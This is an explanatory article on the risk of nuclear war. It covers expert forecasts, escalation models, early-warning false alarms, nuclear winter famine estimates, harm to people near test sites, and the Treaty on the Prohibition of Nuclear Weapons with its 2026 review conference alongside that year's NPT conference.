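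Launch notices are meant to prevent false alarms like the Norwegian one. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day ahead. The agreement is separate from New START, so it did not end when that treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had said in 2023 that it would keep to the 1988 agreement. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but these do not cover cruise missiles like the BrahMos. In 2000, the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened.

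A government can also look for faults in its own system without waiting for a rival. In a "failsafe" review, independent experts search for ways that an error, a cyberattack or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The findings are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviews have changed.

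### China's early-warning system

For decades, a false alarm in China could not have led to a quick launch, because the country had little early warning and stored its warheads away from its missiles. It is now building an early-warning system of satellites and radars. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's forces says the satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. It also says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. An enemy can target silos because they don't move, which gives leaders a reason to launch the missiles before they are destroyed.

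China may intend this to protect its ability to retaliate, as Kristensen and Korda think. But it would create a third large warning system that could produce a false alarm while missiles are ready to fire, which adds another term to the sum in the fault-tree model. The Soviet satellites raised their most serious alarm in their first year of formal service, and Chinese operators will also have to learn which signals to distrust. The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1988 agreement to notify each other of missile launches.

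The added risk depends on how China responds to an alarm. If it raises readiness and waits for an explosion before launching, as the Soviet Union planned to, a false alarm would probably end without a launch. If it plans to fire before the first warhead lands, its leaders will face the same short deadline as an American president, with less experience of false alarms.

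## How likely nuclear war is, and what the number of holders changes

A nuclear war could also start without a false alarm, for example if a leader used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in a conventional war. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, which is too few to calculate a rate from, so most estimates of the total risk come from asking people for their judgement.

### What experts and forecasters expect

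In 2024, the largest survey of this kind asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The median specialist said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that a later article based on the survey gives the same medians for specialists and superforecasters.

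Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a study of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons over longer periods, though not at predicting changes to borders. But few of the experts in the 2024 survey came from eastern Europe or East Asia, where several of the most dangerous rivalries are. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in a similar tournament in 2022 hardly changed either group's views, so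 debate may not settle the matter.

Participants in the 2024 survey also estimated which rivalry would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. According to Open Nuclear Network, which helped run the survey, they gave on average 26 per cent to Russia and NATO, 20 per cent to the Korean Peninsula, 19 per cent to India and Pakistan, 14 per cent to Israel and Iran, and 13 per cent to China and the United States, leaving 8 per cent for everything else.

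If fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe would triple. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double it. The experts put the chance of the invasion by 2030 at 25 per cent and the chance of the fighting at 5 per cent. An accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median forecast unchanged, though about 15 per cent of participants would lower their forecasts because they thought the shock would push governments to act.

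The most popular policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by a quarter. Failsafe reviews of each government's own systems came second, with an expected cut of 20 per cent. The median expert thought ending the American president's sole authority to order a launch would cut the risk by 10 per cent, though 8 per cent of experts thought it would increase the risk. The median expert expected six policies together, including these three, to halve the risk, but saw only a 15 per cent chance that governments would set up the network.

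### How a crisis might escalate

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, asked about particular crises instead of the whole world. They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, each with 12 to 14 specialists and forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of moving from one of these steps to the next:

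1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary sets off a nuclear weapon in the region, outside its own territory. Even a test counts.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state.

Participants could also add routes that skipped steps. Their estimates for the last step differed enormously, by twenty orders of magnitude in one of the China scenarios. Kwong and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about escalation, not to the method. That probably explains the disagreement about each step, but multiplying the probabilities together magnifies it. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1 per cent arrives at one in 10 billion. Some participants also struggled with conditional probability.

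There are 16 possible routes to all-out war, but on average each participant put 70 to 75 per cent of the chance on a single one. They disagreed about which one, and as a group named between five and eight different routes for each scenario, so many of them must have been overconfident. In about two-thirds of the answers, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an American state.

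Participants agreed more about nuclear alerts. If the adversary put its forces on alert, they thought there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Kwong and colleagues therefore want governments to pay more attention to preventing early alerts. They also regret giving each workshop a different adversary, which makes the results hard to compare.

### From two decades to a century

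If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The experts' 5 per cent over 21 years is therefore about 0.24 per cent a year. The table extends this and some of the survey's other answers to a century.

| Forecast | By 2045 | Each year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Median expert | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
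| Median member of the public | 10% | 0.50% | 39% |
| Expert at the upper quartile | 18.5% | 0.97% | 62% |

The rate is probably not constant, because the danger rises and falls with events. Professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. That autumn, American intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson, but neither happened. Such peaks would not much change the total risk for the century if the average rate stayed the same. But nobody knows what the average will be in the 2080s, when the arsenals and alliances could be very different.

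Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the estimated chance of a catastrophe over a century. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.97 per cent a year, the rates implied by the lower and upper quartiles of the experts' estimates. The chance of a catastrophe by 2045 is then about 10 per cent. Extrapolating from that at a single constant rate gives 39 per cent over a century, but allowing for the two possible rates gives 33 per cent, because a world that reaches 2045 safely is more likely to have the low rate.

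The estimates are also inconsistent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is about 0.06 per cent a year, slightly more than the 2024 superforecasters gave for 10 million deaths, although 10 million deaths must be at least as likely as the much larger toll. In a 2005 survey, the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. The fault-tree model of false alarms gives a median of 0.9 per cent a year for a mistaken American or Russian launch alone, nearly four times the 2024 experts' figure for a catastrophe from any cause. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) says that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

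### Adding up the rivalries

The numbers are still useful for asking what would change the risk. In a simple model, the yearly risk is a sum over pairs of rivals:

Total risk = the sum of *r*(*i*, *j*), where *r*(*i*, *j*) is the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe between states *i* and *j*

Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that could plausibly lead to nuclear war. The experts' rate of 0.24 per cent a year is the same as 240 in 100,000, and the survey's shares divide it roughly like this:

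| Rivalry | Pairs of nuclear-armed states | Yearly risk, in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 3 | 62 |
| Korean Peninsula | 1 | 48 |
| India and Pakistan | 1 | 46 |
| Israel and Iran | 0 | 34 |
| China and the United States | 1 | 31 |
| Everything else | 30 | 19 |

Six of the 36 pairs account for 78 per cent of the risk. The other 30 average about 0.6 each, even if we assign them everything in the last row.

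A tenth nuclear-armed state would create nine new pairs of states. If it had no serious rival, those pairs would add about 6 to the total of 240, an increase of 2 per cent. If one of the pairs was as dangerous as India and Pakistan, the nine would add about 51, or 21 per cent, almost all of it from that one pair.

The experts expected a larger effect. The median expert would raise the forecast by 50 per cent if Iran acquired nuclear weapons and by 30 per cent if some other state did. The median superforecaster would raise it by 20 per cent in either case, close to the model's result for a state with a rival. The experts may have considered that more countries could then acquire weapons, which the model leaves out. Respondents were also estimating how their forecasts would change on hearing the news, so their answers include whatever else they would infer from it about the state of the world.

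### Adding twenty countries with reactors

If twenty more countries built power reactors, the number of countries with them would rise from 32 to 52, but the number of nuclear-armed pairs would stay at 36 and the yearly risk at 240. Civilian technology can raise that risk only indirectly, through a new nuclear-armed state or a war over a nuclear plant.

Miller's data can be used to make a rough upper estimate of how many more nuclear-armed states new reactors might lead to. Countries with nuclear power programmes started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 per cent a year, against 0.20 per cent for other countries. If reactors caused the whole difference, twenty new reactor countries would start about 1.3 extra weapons programmes in 21 years. About four in ten of the weapons programmes in Miller's data produced a bomb, so we would expect roughly half an extra nuclear-armed state. Even if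 every such state had a rival as dangerous as India's or Pakistan's, the yearly risk would be about 11 per cent higher at the end of the period. Miller found no clear evidence that reactors have any effect, so the increase could be zero.

The rivalry between Israel and Iran shows how civilian nuclear technology can lead to war even when no new state gets the bomb. Iran has no bomb, but Israel and the United States attacked it over enrichment plants that it called peaceful. Israel and Iran have other reasons to be enemies, so only part of the 34 in the table comes from the nuclear dispute. More enrichment plants could start more such disputes, but reactors that run on imported fuel are much less likely to do so.

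The model treats each pair separately, although a war between China and the United States could draw in Russia or North Korea. It also assumes that a new pair can only add risk.

### Waltz and Sagan

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected that last assumption. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than none, though a rapid one could be destabilising. Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge who is stronger and expect to win with bearable losses. Waltz thought this mistake is hard to make with nuclear weapons, because everyone knows how much damage a few warheads can do. The closer an attacker comes to a major victory, the more likely the other side is to retaliate, so any fighting should stay limited. A country that can deter an attack also has less need to seize territory for protection.

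On this view, the risk between a new pair of nuclear-armed rivals would be close to zero, and the weapons could also prevent conventional wars, a benefit the model does not count. But Waltz relied partly on the dominance of two superpowers, which made it clear who threatened whom. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage.

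Scott Sagan replied to Waltz in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter of the book they wrote together. He says stable deterrence requires that no state attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, that each side be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and that neither use its weapons by accident or without authority. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because it is in their interest. Sagan objects that the arsenals are run by military organisations, which follow fixed routines and protect their own interests. He adds that officers are more inclined than civilians to fight now if they expect a stronger enemy later, and that many new nuclear states have weak civilian control of the military. He compares the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and says it does not prove that others can do it safely.

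The attacks on Iran fit neither account well. Waltz thought preventive strikes were unlikely because the attacker would have to keep repeating them or occupy the country. Israel and the United States did have to repeat their attack, but this deterred them less than he expected. Sagan puts most of the blame on military officers, but elected leaders ordered these attacks.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Their claims are also very hard to test. At the rate in the table, India and Pakistan would go more than 2,000 years on average before a nuclear catastrophe, so a few decades without one are weak evidence for either side.

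### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at what it called militant camps in Pakistan and in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then fought for four days with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one close to the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. In the 2024 survey, the median expert had given a 20 per cent chance of a serious conflict between India and Pakistan by 2030, with 500 deaths as the threshold. The two governments acknowledged far fewer deaths than that in the May fighting.

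A supporter of Waltz can point out that two bitter enemies fought without using nuclear weapons or invading each other, and stopped within days. Waltz claimed that nuclear weapons made victory too dangerous to pursue, not that they made all fighting impossible.

Someone who agrees with Sagan can reply that the two countries have fought repeatedly since their nuclear tests of 1998, and that this time India struck much deeper into Pakistan than in 1999 or 2019. South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week Realism and Nuclear South Asia* quotes an earlier passage in which Sagan wrote that shared possession of the bomb had not produced stable deterrence in South Asia. Some political scientists think the weapons may even encourage smaller clashes, because each side trusts the other not to escalate them. They call this the stability-instability paradox.

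Even the nuclear signals can be read both ways. On 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the country's nuclear command authority, but the defence minister then denied it. The episode could have been a deliberate warning that helped end the fighting, or a sign of confusion at the top of a nuclear-armed state.

The crisis changed few minds because its peaceful end was weak evidence about how likely such crises are to turn nuclear. Suppose an optimist puts that chance at 0.1 per cent and a pessimist puts it at 5 per cent. Both expect a peaceful end, so an observer who had thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the optimist by just 51 to 49. After ten such crises without nuclear use, the odds would still be only 62 to 38.

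## Harm to countries without nuclear weapons, and the treaty they made

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause many people in other countries to starve to death. Smoke from burning cities might dim the sun around the world for years and ruin harvests, even in countries with no nuclear weapons or reactors. Scientists disagree about how severe this would be, but nuclear tests have already harmed people who had no say in them. In 2017, 122 countries responded to both dangers by adopting a treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

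### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. The fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind and carries smoke upwards. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the soot rises further. Some may reach the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the globe.

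Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Scientists call this a nuclear winter. Even a few degrees of cooling can ruin a harvest, because it shortens the growing season and brings frost when crops cannot survive it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand might feed itself, assumes that crops would suffer in both hemispheres even if every bomb fell in the northern one.

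Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine in Nature Food in 2022. They took six amounts of soot from earlier studies of possible wars and used a climate model to predict the weather that would follow. They then used other models to estimate the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and the catch of ocean fish. Finally, they calculated how many people in each country would have no food by the end of the second year after the war if everyone else ate just enough to survive and countries stopped trading food.

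| Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

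The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. In every scenario, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions do.

*Extinction of the human species* gives the study's death tolls as more than 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between Russia and the United States. The first figure assumes weapons that India and Pakistan are not known to have. The two countries have roughly 350 warheads in total, and outside analysts think most have yields of 40 kilotons or less. The table's second and third rows are closer to the largest war they could fight today, which would still leave about a billion people without food.

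Some of the study's assumptions are pessimistic. Governments would probably not stop all trade, and farmers could switch to hardier crops. But Xia and colleagues left out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse.

Most of the harm would fall on countries that took no part in the war. In the worst case, northern countries with short growing seasons would lose almost all their crops, while Australia and New Zealand would do better than most. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, told a UN conference that more than 95 per cent of Finland's people would lack adequate nutrition within two years (IPPNW, 2026).

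### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, but few doubt that this much soot would cause a terrible famine.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied the smallest war in the table. They simulated the fire rather than assuming how high the smoke would go, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target. In the simulation, no firestorm formed, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was slight. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected with two colleagues that a suburb contains much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city and that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team replied that its conclusion held with more fuel.

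A group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depended on how much fuel there was per square metre. The smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere when there was little fuel, but with as much as a dense city centre might hold, enough soot reached the stratosphere to cool the climate for several years.

Real fires support parts of both arguments. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. In 1991, some of the scientists behind the nuclear-winter theory warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it to more than 20 kilometres. This confirms that soot can rise as the theory predicts, although the amounts were tiny compared with those in the larger war scenarios.

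At the request of Congress, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They found large uncertainties at every stage, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. They gave no death toll of their own and called for better data on how cities burn and for a joint comparison of the climate models. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a paper on how people could eat after such a disaster, lists similar unknowns, including how many cities would burn, how much smoke they would produce and how long the smoke would last.

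The Los Alamos result is reassuring about a small war but much less so about a large one. Even if only one twenty-fifth of the soot in the last row of the table reached the stratosphere, that would be 6 million tonnes. This is slightly more than in the first row, where Xia and colleagues expect about 255 million people to go without food. A war between major exporters of grain and fertiliser would also cause hunger abroad through lost trade, however much soot reached the stratosphere.

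The UN General Assembly has set up an independent scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war. IPPNW describes this as the first comprehensive UN study of its kind in nearly four decades. The World Health Organization is also updating its assessment, which is more than thirty years old.

### People near the test sites

The nuclear-armed states have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945. More than a third took place in four territories, each governed by another country when testing there began.

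| Place | Tested by | Years | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | United States | 1946–1958 | 67 |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Soviet Union | 1949–1989 | 456 |
| Algeria | France | 1960–1966 | 17 |
| French Polynesia | France | 1966–1996 | 193 |

The worst single exposure followed the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, and fallout drifted over inhabited islands. American forces took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, many of whom already had burns and were losing their hair. They went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the island was still contaminated.

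Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout from nuclear tests would cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshall Islanders, in addition to about 10,600 that would occur anyway. That is 1.6 per cent of the total, but among the 82 people who were on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll in March 1954, the researchers attributed about 55 per cent of all cancers to the tests.

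The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions above ground or at the surface in Kazakhstan, upwind of farming villages. A team that followed nearly 20,000 villagers reported in 2005 that cancer deaths rose with the estimated radiation dose. The size of the effect is uncertain because researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later and the comparison villages differed in other ways.

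Algeria is the least studied of the four, and nobody has published a good long-term study of the health of people living near the test sites. In May 1962, an underground test called Béryl burst out of the mountain and sent a radioactive cloud over soldiers, local people and two French ministers who had come to watch. Algeria became independent later that year, but the agreement that ended the war allowed France to continue testing there.

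In 2021, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues used declassified documents to recalculate radiation doses from nuclear tests in French Polynesia. They concluded that a single test in 1974 had exposed about 110,000 people, roughly nine-tenths of the population, to enough radiation to meet the threshold for French compensation. The number of resulting cancers seems to be much smaller. French researchers estimated in 2023 that fallout may have caused 2.3 per cent of the territory's thyroid cancers, with a range of 0.6 to 7.7 per cent.

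IPPNW puts the worldwide toll of testing at about a million extra cancer deaths. Estimates like this come from multiplying a very small risk by the billions of people who each received a tiny dose, and nobody can detect such deaths in health records. The estimates could be right, but they are much less certain than the findings from Rongelap. They also leave out losses such as the atolls and grazing land that people can no longer use.

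### From three conferences to a treaty

Arms control talks had mostly been about the balance between rival arsenals. In the 2010s, a group of governments without nuclear weapons tried to get diplomats to start from what the weapons do to people, as campaigners had done in winning bans on landmines and cluster bombs. Norway held the first conference on the subject in Oslo in 2013, and Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014. Doctors, climate scientists and survivors gave evidence. Relief organisations said they could not cope with even one nuclear explosion in a city.

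At the end of the third conference, in Vienna, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Separate treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but no treaty banned nuclear weapons for all countries. More than 120 governments eventually endorsed Austria's promise, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* (Fihn, 2022) traces the treaty back to the Vienna conference. Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) at the time of the address. The coalition had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

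Negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) at the UN on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after fifty countries had ratified it.

By December 2026, 75 countries had joined the treaty and another 26 had signed but not ratified it. These 101 are a majority of the world's countries, but fewer than voted for the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed, nor has any NATO member. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided two years later not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024.

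### What members promise

Article 1 of the treaty forbids members from developing, testing, making, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not help anyone else do these things or let another country station nuclear weapons on their soil. A country that hosts American bombs, such as Belgium, would therefore have to have them removed before or soon after joining.

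Under Article 4, a state with nuclear weapons can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first, as South Africa did before joining the NPT, and then let inspectors confirm that none remain. Or it can join first, take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them under a plan that the other members approve. It must submit this plan within 60 days, according to the treaty text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

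SIPRI reports that the treaty's members have set a deadline of ten years for destroying the weapons, with up to five more if a state runs into unexpected difficulties. A country with 5,000 warheads would have to dismantle 500 a year to meet the ten-year deadline. That is feasible, since the United States dismantled more than a thousand a year in the early 1990s.

Articles 6 and 7 deal with past harm. A member must help people under its jurisdiction who have been injured by nuclear weapons, and clean up contaminated land. Other members should help pay for this if they can. Article 7 also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it harmed. But the governments that carried out the tests have not joined, so most of the duty falls on the countries where the explosions took place.

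*Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, calls help for victims a key test of whether the treaty can do more than prohibit nuclear weapons. It recommends that members agree on how to share the cost and the work.

### The first review conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review its first five years. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

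WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts almost 150 participating countries by adding 75 members, 26 signatories and 46 observers. That total is probably too high, because it includes every member and signatory, whether or not they came. Only 55 members attended the previous meeting, in March 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. Attendance does seem to have risen, though. Melissa Parke, Fihn's successor at ICAN, says in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) that more countries took part than in any earlier meeting.

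In the declaration, whose title begins "Strengthening the implementation of the Treaty amid growing nuclear risk", the members rejected nuclear deterrence, the idea that a threat to retaliate prevents attacks. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Jiji, quotes them as challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". They also called nuclear weapons a threat to "the security of every state", promised to talk to governments outside the treaty and urged them to join.

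In other passages that WGAU quotes, the members expressed alarm at "rhetoric that could normalize the proliferation of nuclear weapons" and at the new types of weapon that nuclear-armed states are developing. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on those states to keep their weapons under human control.

The most practical decision was a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations that offer help. It is voluntary, so its value will depend on what those governments and organisations offer. The members put off creating an international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land, but promised to keep working towards one. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports that they set up a committee for that work, made their group of scientific advisers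 permanent and chose Indonesia to chair their next meeting, in late 2028.

### Who should have a say

Supporters of the treaty argue that a country that could starve because of a nuclear war has a right to help decide whether anyone keeps the weapons. The nuclear-armed states chose to run the risk, but countries such as Finland or the Marshall Islands have no vote on an order to launch. The experts surveyed in 2024 implied a yearly chance of about 46 in 100,000 of a nuclear catastrophe between India and Pakistan. If such a war left 255 million people without food, as in the mildest of Xia's scenarios, the expected toll would be about 117,000 famine deaths a year. If that scenario had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the expected toll would still be about 12,000 a year.

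Nuclear-armed states reply that this ignores the benefit of nuclear weapons. When the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend to ever join it. They argued that it disregarded the security situation and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and north Asia for more than seventy years. If deterrence did keep the peace, countries without nuclear weapons have also benefited, because another world war would have hurt them too.

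For allies under the American nuclear umbrella, joining the treaty can conflict with their alliance commitments. Germany's delegate told the treaty's first meeting in 2022 that joining would "collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence", according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. NATO describes itself as a nuclear alliance, and several of its members host American nuclear bombs or train to deliver them, which the TPNW forbids. A defence treaty with a nuclear-armed state does not always prevent a country from joining, since the Philippines has one with the United States, Kazakhstan has one with Russia, and both have joined.

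Critics also say the treaty puts uneven pressure on governments. Campaigners can organise freely in Britain or the Netherlands but not in Russia, China or North Korea. If public disapproval worked, it might disarm the democracies and leave their rivals armed. Supporters answer that the treaty does not require anyone to disarm alone, and that nuclear-armed states could negotiate joint cuts before joining. That answer is reasonable, but persuading rivals to disarm together is the hardest part, and those negotiations have stalled for years.

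allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, quotes the review conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. He said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever without using them, deliberately or by accident. He has the arithmetic on his side, because even a small yearly risk becomes large over enough time. But his argument does not settle how soon the weapons should go, or whether the last steps of disarmament would be more dangerous than what came before. If two rivals had ten warheads each, one that had secretly kept a hundred would have a great advantage.

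### Verification

Critics attach so much importance to inspections because of that possibility. A member that never had nuclear weapons must keep any safeguards agreement it already has with the IAEA. If it has none, it must accept the basic kind, which does not include the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol.

Supporters point out that the NPT does not require the protocol either, and that countries already bound by the protocol cannot use the new treaty to drop it. The rules are also stricter for states that disarm, whose safeguards must both account for what they declare and give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

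The bigger gap concerns the warheads themselves. Under the treaty, a "competent international authority" would oversee their destruction, but the members still have to choose one. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the review conference, lists that choice and the technology the body would use as still under discussion. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how to build one. American, Russian and British scientists have worked on this for decades, but no country has yet used their methods to dismantle an arsenal.

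Critics say this proves the treaty is unfinished. Its defenders reply that there is nothing yet to inspect, because no state with nuclear weapons has applied to join, and that the members could hardly design the procedure without countries that know how warheads are made. Both points are fair. The missing details do not explain why no nuclear-armed state has wanted to join, but they would matter a great deal if one did.

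### The NPT conference of 2026

The nuclear-armed states and their allies also say that the TPNW weakens the NPT by giving governments a rival forum and dividing NPT members. NATO called the NPT a cornerstone before the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, according to Times of Oman's *NATO commits to nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Supporters of the TPNW see it as a way to carry out the NPT's promise of disarmament.

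The NPT is in trouble, but other disputes explain its recent failures better than the TPNW does. In 2015, the review conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia rejected a text that mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. In 2026, the members could not agree on what to say about Iran. No country has left the NPT in order to rely on the TPNW.

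The 2026 conference lasted four weeks, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he said, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). An early draft contained long passages on Iran's failure to comply with inspections and on the attacks on its nuclear sites. By the fourth draft, only one paragraph on Iran remained, including a line saying that the country could never seek nuclear weapons. The paragraph was in brackets to show that it was still in dispute. The president never put this last draft to a decision.

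The American delegate said the United States would have accepted the fourth draft and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country and that the real violation was the refusal of nuclear-armed states to disarm.

Even if the members had agreed on the document, it would have placed few demands on the nuclear-armed states. The president had removed or softened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the growth of arsenals. He had also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but the TPNW's members included one in their own declaration that December.

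The TPNW's members agreed much more easily because every state with a vote had already renounced nuclear weapons. Agreement is harder at the NPT conference, which includes five of the states that would have to disarm. The NPT conference's failure is therefore better evidence about the chances of disarmament than the TPNW conference's success is.

The final NPT draft was the first at an NPT review conference to mention the effects of nuclear testing on people and the environment, according to Inter Press Service. ICAN credited campaigners and affected communities for this. The fourth draft also kept a reference to the TPNW.

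The two sides disagreed sharply at the conference about the NPT's basic bargain. InDepthNews quotes the closing American statement as "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that nuclear-armed states are wrong to assume they can break their promises while others keep theirs. The treaty's legal duties remain in force, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

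### Evidence that the ban has changed anything

Supporters never expected the nuclear-armed states to sign quickly. They hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons, so that governments find it harder to defend them in public and companies to raise money for them. They take earlier bans as their model. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but for years it largely stopped using and making landmines.

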